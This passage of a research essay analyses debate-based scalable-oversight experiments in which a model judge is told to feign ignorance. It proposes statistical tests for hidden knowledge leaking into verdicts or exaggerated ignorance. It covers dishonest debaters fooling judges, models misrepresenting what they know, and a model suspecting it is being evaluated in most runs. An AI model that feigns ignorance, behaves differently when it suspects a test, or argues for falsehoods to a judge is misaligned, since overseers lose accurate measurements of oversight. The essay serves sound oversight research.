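Suppose the xenon judge answers 200 two-option questions this way and gets 124 right, or 62%. If it were guessing, its score would vary around 50% with a standard error of

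√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The judge's score is 12 points above chance, which is 3.4 standard errors. Guessing would produce a score this high less than once in a thousand attempts. A score of 38% would be just as unlikely and would point to overacting.

A truly ignorant judge may also beat chance, because candidate answers contain clues. A made-up false answer may sound too extreme or fit the question badly. Khan and colleagues' human judges got 60% of the questions right without having read the stories, so a score of 62% could involve no leakage. But a score of 50% doesn't rule out leakage, because overacting can cancel its effect.

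A judge that really guesses on every question can still leak later, because an argument can trigger recognition. In the worked xenon example, suppose the judge uses none of its knowledge when it sees only the question (s = 0). Then a debater mentions xenon difluoride, the judge recognises the answer, and s rises to 0.5. The judge's probability for the true answer rises from 50% before the debate to 62% afterwards. The researcher would credit the debate with the improvement, although its arguments favoured the false answer and would have left an ignorant judge at 27%. Detecting this requires tests in which the judge reads arguments.

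### Comparing with questions the model cannot know

A researcher can compare the judge's score on questions it knows the answers to with its score on questions it cannot know the answers to, rather than with chance. The prompt and debate format stay the same. If the two sets are equally hard, a higher score on the known questions suggests leakage, and a lower score suggests that the judge is overacting its ignorance.

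Forecasting researchers have used events from after a model's training cutoff for this comparison. A researcher could extend their work by using such events to check a debate judge that feigns ignorance. This would require waiting for enough suitable events and knowing when the model's knowledge really ends.

Invented facts avoid both problems. In a small debate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of the politics and history of three fictional continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read the description and argued for opposing answers to questions about it, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy relative to its rival's. The judge could not read the description. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates when the judge was a third copy of the same model. It won 18.6% when the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

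So a judge that knows nothing about the subject can still be right 98% of the time after a debate, and a 98% score from the xenon judge would not by itself be evidence of leakage. The experiment didn't measure how often the judges could pick the right answer without a debate, so clues in the candidate answers may have helped them. The gap between the two judges also illustrates why the comparison should use the same model.

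A lower score doesn't always mean the judge is overacting. In some runs, the larger judge could ask another model whether the description supported a debater's claim. With two such questions, the dishonest debater's share of wins rose from 1.9% to 9.4%, partly because the judge misunderstood some of the answers. A judge might also misunderstand fragments of leaked knowledge, which would lower its score.

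The main weakness of this test is that it is hard to show that the known and unknowable questions are equally difficult. Debaters who can quote a description also produce different transcripts from debaters who rely on what they learned in training. The comparison also needs more questions, because the baseline is now an estimate. If the judge gets 62% of 200 known questions right and 50% of 200 unknowable ones, the 12-point difference is only 2.4 standard errors.

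Another option is to add knowledge to a model rather than look for questions it can't answer. Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising a fictional person, Dr Soriel Anvik. The model's persuasiveness rating for the bare claim "Soriel Anvik is honest" then rose from 1 to 6 out of 7, and its rating for one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking cases, and the average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the ratings of the same arguments changed because of the model's new beliefs, not because it had become better at recognising the truth.

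This method comes close to providing the ideal comparison for the xenon judge, which is a version of the same model that never learned the fact. A researcher could teach one of two copies of a model about an invented chemical discovery, tell that copy to act as if it had never heard of it, and have both copies judge the same debates. The questions would be identical, so the researcher wouldn't have to match them for difficulty. This use of the method is a proposal. Zahraei and colleagues didn't tell their model to feign ignorance, and they repeated the documents many times in training, which may have produced stronger beliefs than ordinary training does.

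### Changing the decisive fact

Twin items keep the wording the same but change the fact that determines the right answer. Zhang's scenes with different hidden facts are one example. For the xenon judge, a suitable twin replaces xenon with neon, another noble gas. Chemists have never made a compound of neon and fluorine, so the right answer is reversed.

The same two speeches can be used for both xenon and neon. One debater argues that fluorine attracts electrons strongly enough to bond even with this gas, and the other replies that a full outer shell prevents it. A judge who knows no chemistry should find the first speech about equally convincing in both debates. A judge that accepts the speech much more often for xenon is leaking, while one that accepts it much more often for neon is overacting. Nobody seems to have run this test on debate judges feigning ignorance.

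The speeches would have to leave out dates, names of compounds and anything else true of only one element. That would make them less like a real debate and remove some of the details that the judge might recognize. A layperson who has seen neon signs but never heard of xenon might also have different hunches about the two names. The researcher therefore needs to test many pairs of elements, including some in which the more familiar name goes with the false claim.

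With enough pairs, the researcher can separate a preference for familiar names from knowledge of the facts. Lee and colleagues did this in their survey study, which compared real products and organisations with invented twins. They took the real item's rating minus its twin's and averaged this difference separately over items with good and bad records, then calculated

familiarity = (difference for good items + difference for bad items) / 2

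content = (difference for good items − difference for bad items) / 2

For household chemicals, the differences were 0.285 and −0.565, which gives −0.140 for familiarity and 0.425 for content. For brands, they were 0.505 and 0.631, which gives 0.568 for familiarity and −0.063 for content. So the models' ratings of chemicals mostly reflected whether the record was good or bad, while their ratings of brands mostly reflected that the names were real. The calculation assumes that familiarity affects good and bad items equally, and that good and bad records have equal and opposite effects.

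The choice of twin also affects the result. In the other study by Lee and colleagues, which gave judges false reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell 22.0 points when the replacement was plausible and more than twice as far when it was a random answer of the same type. Replacing a person's name with a famous one caused more errors than replacing it with an obscure one. A far-fetched twin may therefore exaggerate how much a judge leaks in ordinary debates.

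### Checking verdicts against the model's own beliefs

Leakage should make a judge's verdicts follow what the model believes, even when the arguments stay the same. To test this, the researcher first asks the model each question several times without telling it to feign ignorance. The answers show what it believes and how confidently. The researcher then tells the model to feign ignorance, has it judge debates, and checks whether its verdicts lean towards those beliefs.

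The most informative questions for detecting leakage are the ones the model gets confidently wrong on its own. If it keeps choosing its wrong answer when the debate favours the true one, good judgement of the arguments can't be the reason. Counting how often the verdict matches the model's belief isn't enough, because when the belief is true, a model that judges the arguments well will often reach the same answer as one that remembers it.

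Another way to separate beliefs from arguments is to give the same transcript to two models with different beliefs. In the formula for the worked example, both verdicts contain the same e, so subtracting one from the other leaves

difference in log-odds = s × (k₁ − k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ come from the two models' uninstructed answers. Suppose that one model is 95% confident that xenon forms compounds (k₁ = 2.94) and the other is undecided (k₂ = 0). After the misleading debate, their log-odds are 0.47 and −1. The difference is 1.47, so s = 1.47 / 2.94 = 0.5. A negative value would indicate overacting.

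This proposed calculation assumes that both models suppress the same share of their knowledge and give the arguments the same weight. Using many questions, with each model better informed on about half of them, would reduce the effect of general differences between the models.

Published studies have used simpler versions. In the study with false reference answers, Lee and colleagues first had each judge answer the question itself, then compared how it marked responses when the reference agreed with its own answer and when it didn't. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models score debates in which both sides used the same speech structure. On claims about harmful stereotypes, GPT-4o mini scored the true side 2.05 points higher than the false side, and Llama 3.1 8B scored it 0.62 points higher. Swapping the debaters' positions didn't remove the preference. That study assumed that each model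 believed the truth, which is reasonable for well-known falsehoods but not for obscure questions.

Measuring beliefs is the difficult part. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recommends measuring judges' prior beliefs and testing whether debate reduces their influence, but calls its own method of measuring models' beliefs relatively weak. A model's uninstructed answer also misses anything the model would recognise but can't recall.

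### Giving the false side the better argument

In a final test, the researcher gives the true side a weak argument and the false side a strong one. An ignorant judge should usually choose the false side, while a judge that leaks may still choose the true one. An overacting judge would also choose the false side, so to distinguish it from an ignorant judge, the researcher also needs debates in which the true side has the strong argument.

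The table applies the worked example to both kinds of debate. The misleading debate has e = −1, as before, and the reversed debate has e = 1.

| Judge | s | Chance given to the truth, strong false argument | Chance given to the truth, strong true argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all its knowledge | 1 | 87% | 98% |
| Feigns ignorance, half successfully | 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| Genuinely ignorant | 0 | 27% | 73% |
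| Overacts | −0.5 | 8% | 38% |

The ignorant judge's two figures add up to 100% because it follows only the stronger argument. The half-successful judge's figures add up to 154% and the overacting judge's to 46%. Averaging a judge's two log-odds cancels the effect of the arguments and leaves s × k, the influence of its knowledge. This works only if the two debates are equally lopsided, which the researcher could check by showing them to people who don't know the answers.

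Zahraei and colleagues published a version of the first half of this test, with ratings instead of verdicts. The models typically rated bare claims they agreed with 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness, and well-written arguments for the opposite side 1 or 2. In one example, "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6 and the same sentence with "can" scored 1. Human raters gave both a 1. Developers train models not to endorse dangerous claims, so low scores for them may reflect caution as well as knowledge. A question about xenon would be a better test. Using both halves on a judge told to feign ignorance is again a proposal.

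Even a judge that follows the strong argument in both directions may not be ignorant. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations shifted models' verdicts about answers to questions on images, with the image, question and answer unchanged. They shifted verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive text did. A judge may accept a strong enough argument despite having knowledge that contradicts it, so the researcher should vary the strength of the arguments. A judge that leaks will need a stronger false argument to change its verdict than an ignorant judge would.

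All of these tests also assume that the judge behaves the same way in the real experiment. Current models may not, because they often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. A very lopsided debate or a question with no transcript might reveal the test to the judge, which might then follow its instruction more carefully than usual. Mixing the test items with ordinary debates of the same length and layout would make this less likely.

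## What leakage does to conclusions about oversight

Whether a judge's leakage is too small to matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from its verdicts.

Suppose that genuinely ignorant judges get 70% of questions right after a debate, 55% after a consultancy and 50% when they answer directly. The researcher instead uses a judge that feigns ignorance. Leaked knowledge decides 40% of its verdicts and is right 95% of the time. On the other questions, the judge does exactly as well as an ignorant one. These numbers are illustrative, but 40% is not far-fetched, since the cutoff instruction left about half of the models' advantage in place in the forecasting test by Li and colleagues. The judge's score under each protocol is

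score = λ × a + (1 − λ) × g

where λ is the share of verdicts that leaked knowledge decides, a is how often that knowledge is right, and g is an ignorant judge's score. (The s in the xenon example measured how much knowledge remained in a single verdict, whereas λ counts verdicts.) For debate, this gives 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The table shows the other scores, along with two cases in which leakage differs between protocols.

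| Share of verdicts that leakage decides | Debate | Consultancy | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (genuinely ignorant judge) | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| 40% under every protocol | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| 20% for debate, 60% for consultancy, 40% for direct answering | 75% | 79% | 68% |
| 40% for debate and consultancy, none for direct answering | 80% | 71% | 50% |

### Inflated scores and smaller gaps

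When leakage is equal, every score is too high. Developers need oversight most for questions the judge can't answer on its own, and leakage can't raise accuracy on those questions. A researcher who measured 80% accuracy with debate would therefore overestimate its accuracy in real use by 10 points.

The inflation is larger for the protocols that work less well (16 points for consultancy and 18 for direct answering), so the gaps between protocols shrink. Debate's lead over consultancy falls from 15 points to 9, and its gain over direct answering falls from 20 to 12. Smaller gaps are also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding debate's lead over consultancy statistically significant, the researcher would need about 160 questions per protocol with ignorant judges and about 350 with leaking ones. (This assumes different questions for each protocol. Reusing the same ones would probably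 lower both figures.)

Leakage may also differ between protocols. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one side and may rely on its memory for the other. But a debate gives the judge more chances to recognise the true answer, because one debater always argues for it, while a consultant does so only half of the time. Either difference could distort a comparison. For example, if verdicts decided by leakage are 95% accurate, and the rest are 70% accurate in debate and 55% in consultancy, debate's real advantage is 15 points. If leakage decides 20% of debate verdicts and 60% of consultancy verdicts, measured accuracy is 75% for debate and 79% for consultancy, so consultancy looks better. With these leakage rates swapped, the figures are 85% and 63%, which exaggerates debate's advantage. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in judges told to feign ignorance.

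Leakage can also make lying look less effective than it is. Suppose the ignorant judges' 55% accuracy comes from believing an honest consultant 85% of the time and a lying one 75% of the time. A judge with 40% leakage would believe the liar only 47% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that lies usually fail against ignorant judges.

Leakage could distort results like one in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, who looked separately at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right, and Kenton and colleagues warned that training on such verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes. In the equivalent version of debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, although they accepted right ones somewhat less often. A judge with secret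 access to the answers could have made consultancy look safer than it was. However, a judge that was a copy of the consultant would probably share the consultant's mistaken beliefs, so its leaked knowledge would help against lies the consultant was assigned to tell, but not against honest mistakes.

### Subtracting the direct-answering score

One defence of feigned ignorance is that a direct-answering baseline corrects for leakage. Leaked knowledge should raise the judge's score both with and without the debate, so subtracting the score without the debate from the score with it should leave only what the debate added.

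In the worked example, subtraction gives a gain of 12 points instead of 20. It removes the inflation but can't restore the improvement that leakage prevented. If leaked knowledge has already given the judge the right answer, the debate has no error to correct. Carro and colleagues instilled beliefs in their model judges for a similar reason. Judges that started out mostly right left little room to observe a correction.

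If leakage is equal, the researcher can recover the true gain by dividing 12 by 0.6, the share of verdicts that leakage didn't decide. This requires an estimate of λ. An ignorant judge with two options and no clues would get 50% right, and asking the judge the same questions without the instruction would show that its knowledge is 95% accurate. The estimate is then

λ = (68 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.4

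This estimate is sensitive to the assumption that an ignorant judge would get 50% right. If clues in the candidate answers would let such a judge get 60% right, as Khan and colleagues' human judges did without reading the stories, λ is 0.23 and the corrected gain is about 16 points.

The correction also fails if the arguments trigger leakage, as in the last row of the table. Subtraction then gives a gain of 30 points, which is 10 too many. A worthless debate that left ignorant judges at 50% would still appear to add 18 points. So a gain measured with a leaking judge can be too large or too small, and you can't tell which from the direct-answering score alone.

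### Scores well below 100%

Another defence appears in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 post by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan. A reader asked whether the team had checked if the test questions in Kenton and colleagues' debate paper were in the models' training data. A team member doubted that they had checked in any depth, but hoped that any overlap would affect all the methods similarly. The reader then suggested that memorised answers might explain why debate showed no advantage over direct answering.

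The team member accepted that overlap would have some effect but argued that it couldn't be large, because no method's accuracy was close to 100%. The models evidently hadn't memorised every question, and debate could still have shown an advantage on the ones they hadn't. The team member also suspected that the choice of prompts distorted the results more than memorisation did.

This exchange was about memorised test data, but the argument partly holds for judges told to feign ignorance. If leakage is equal across protocols, it can't erase a large gain without pushing scores towards the ceiling. Leakage would have to decide 90% of verdicts to shrink the gain in the worked example from 20 points to 2, and the judge would then get more than 90% right with no debate.

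Leakage can be large even when scores are well below 100%. In the worked example with equal leakage, no score is above 80%, yet leakage decides 40% of the verdicts. Debate's 80% could even come from a judge that leaks on two-thirds of the questions and learns nothing from the debates. Unequal leakage can also erase debate's gain at moderate scores. If leakage decided 44% of direct answers and no debate verdicts, both scores would be 70%. Leakage could be this unequal if the transcript gave the judge something to use instead of its memory.

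Overacting weakens the argument further because it lowers the score while the verdicts still depend on the model's knowledge, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

Research on benchmarks gives some support to the team member's hope that leakage would affect all methods about equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 publicly released models by their scores on published test questions, then again by their scores on paraphrases. A model that has merely memorised a question should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect unequal memorisation, since two models deliberately trained on the test questions of a maths benchmark fell 10 and 17 places when ranked on paraphrases.

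This is reassuring about comparisons between models that take the same test, but it is weaker evidence about comparisons between protocols, since a debate gives the judge much more to read than a bare question does. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the gaps within it are the right size. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the xenon judge either, because it has learned that xenon forms compounds and can use that fact however the question is worded.

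### When the judge secretly knows as much as the critic

Leakage can hide the benefit of debate almost completely if debate helps mainly by showing the judge a better-informed opinion. Elasky and colleagues found evidence that this is mainly how debate helps. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

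Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, where it improved this score by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. When the judge could see the critic's view, it scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage over the judge that saw only the problem and the solution (slightly below zero in one and 0.7 points in the other).

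The judge also had to check the critic's claims, but the judges in the two unsuccessful pairings checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge verified the solution fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, because they had only five pairings and couldn't fully separate the critic's advantage from general differences in capability.

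If the hypothesis is right, leakage is a serious problem for feigned ignorance. In one of the successful pairings, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. Suppose the researcher had instead told Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge as a less capable model would. If the knowledge it was meant to hide still affected its judgments, it would classify solutions about as well as the critic, because the critic would be a copy of the same model. Debate would then add little, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't help weak judges.

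In the worked example, suppose the critic is right 70% of the time and judges adopt its view. An ignorant judge rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points. A leaking judge that scores 68% on its own also ends up at 70%, a gain of only 2 points. The earlier calculation gave 12 points, but it assumed that the debate would still help by the same amount on every question that leakage didn't decide.

Kenton and colleagues observed a similar problem when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the judge was less accurate after reading a debate than when it answered directly. They gave this result little weight because the judge was no weaker than the debaters. A researcher whose judge feigned ignorance badly could get the same result without realising there was a reason to discount it.

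The instruction could also stop the judge from checking the critic's claims. A judge told to act like someone who can't program may stop tracing the code and just summarise what the critic wrote. Debate would then fail because the judge overacted, even if the critic knew much more than the person the judge was playing.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on debate. If the judge is told to feign ignorance, researchers should run these tests with that instruction in the prompt. When the judge already classifies solutions as well as the critic does, finding that debate adds nothing is not evidence about whether it would help weaker judges.

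### An apparent success with human judges

A judge's own knowledge can also make oversight look more successful than it is. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people got 57% right on their own, the model got at most 66%, and people using the model got 75%. People seemed able to extract good answers from a model they couldn't fully trust, for example by cross-examining it.

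In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Longer conversations did not go with better answers, as they might have if cross-examination had been responsible for the success. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

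The numbers in the worked example show how well this strategy can do. Suppose that a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions, is right on 95% of those, and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, the person gets 53% right. With a model that is right 66% of the time, the person can answer the familiar questions and copy the model's answers to the others, which gives

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 66% = 78%

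These figures are close to the 57% and 75% that Bowman and colleagues measured, although the person in this calculation never evaluates anything the model writes. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The advantage also disappears as models improve. The strategy scores 92% with a model that is right 90% of the time on its own, and it adds nothing with a model that is right 95% of the time.

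The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed to the result. The strategy also can't explain Bowman and colleagues' other success, on questions about long stories. People couldn't have known those answers in advance and had only five minutes to consult each story. They got 77% right with the model, compared with 49% alone and 67% for the model's best version, and the length of the conversation had no significant relationship with accuracy.

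Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, where few participants would know the answers. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions. People who could converse with it got 69%, worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who first read its arguments for both options got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The earlier study used different models and questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but its success disappeared when people had little knowledge of their own to use.

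These participants' use of their own knowledge affects the results in much the same way as leakage, although it wasn't leakage because they weren't pretending to know less than they did. Bowman and colleagues tried to limit the problem by excluding one of the five people assigned to MMLU, who got 84% right without help, because the judges were supposed to lack knowledge that the model had. They acknowledged that this introduced a selection effect. Researchers can't exclude the knowledgeable judge when that judge is a model feigning ignorance.

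### What a researcher can still conclude

Low scores can still be informative. If leakage only raises accuracy, an ignorant judge would do no better than one whose knowledge leaks into its judgments. For example, if a judge that feigns ignorance gets only 55% right after a consultancy, an ignorant judge would get at most 55%. That is good evidence that consultancy works badly on those questions. Similarly, if a dishonest debater often fools a judge that secretly knows the answers, it would probably fool an ignorant judge at least as often.

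However, leakage raises accuracy only if the leaked knowledge is right more often than the verdicts it replaces. On obscure questions, the judge's beliefs might be right 60% of the time. If it relied on them for 40% of its verdicts after a debate, its score would be 66%, below the ignorant judge's 70%. Memorised test data doesn't reliably raise scores either. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a maths benchmark that had leaked completely into the training data. The model did better when the developers removed the leaked questions, possibly because their format didn't match the test's.

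Overacting breaks the limit more severely. Suppose the judge overacts on 40% of the debates and gets only 10% of those right. Its score is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46%

The researcher would conclude that debate is useless, although a truly ignorant judge would get 70% right. So before treating a low score as a limit, the researcher needs evidence that the judge isn't exaggerating its ignorance and that its knowledge of those questions is accurate.

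The limit doesn't apply to gaps between protocols, even when it holds for scores. A small gain from debate doesn't mean that an ignorant judge would gain little, because leakage can shrink a gain as well as inflate it. But if leakage is equal across protocols, it preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps. In the worked example, debate's lead over consultancy is three-quarters of its gain over direct answering, both for ignorant judges (15 points out of 20) and for leaking ones (9 out of 12). Researchers can therefore still tell which protocol is best if they can show that leakage is about equal.

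When the amount of leakage is unknown, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single score. Suppose a judge gets 80% right after debates, its knowledge is 95% accurate, and it doesn't overact. Without leakage, an ignorant judge would also get 80%. If leakage decided two-thirds of the verdicts, an ignorant judge would get 50%, no better than guessing. If the tests for leakage showed that it decided at most 20% of the verdicts, the range would narrow to between 76% and 80%.
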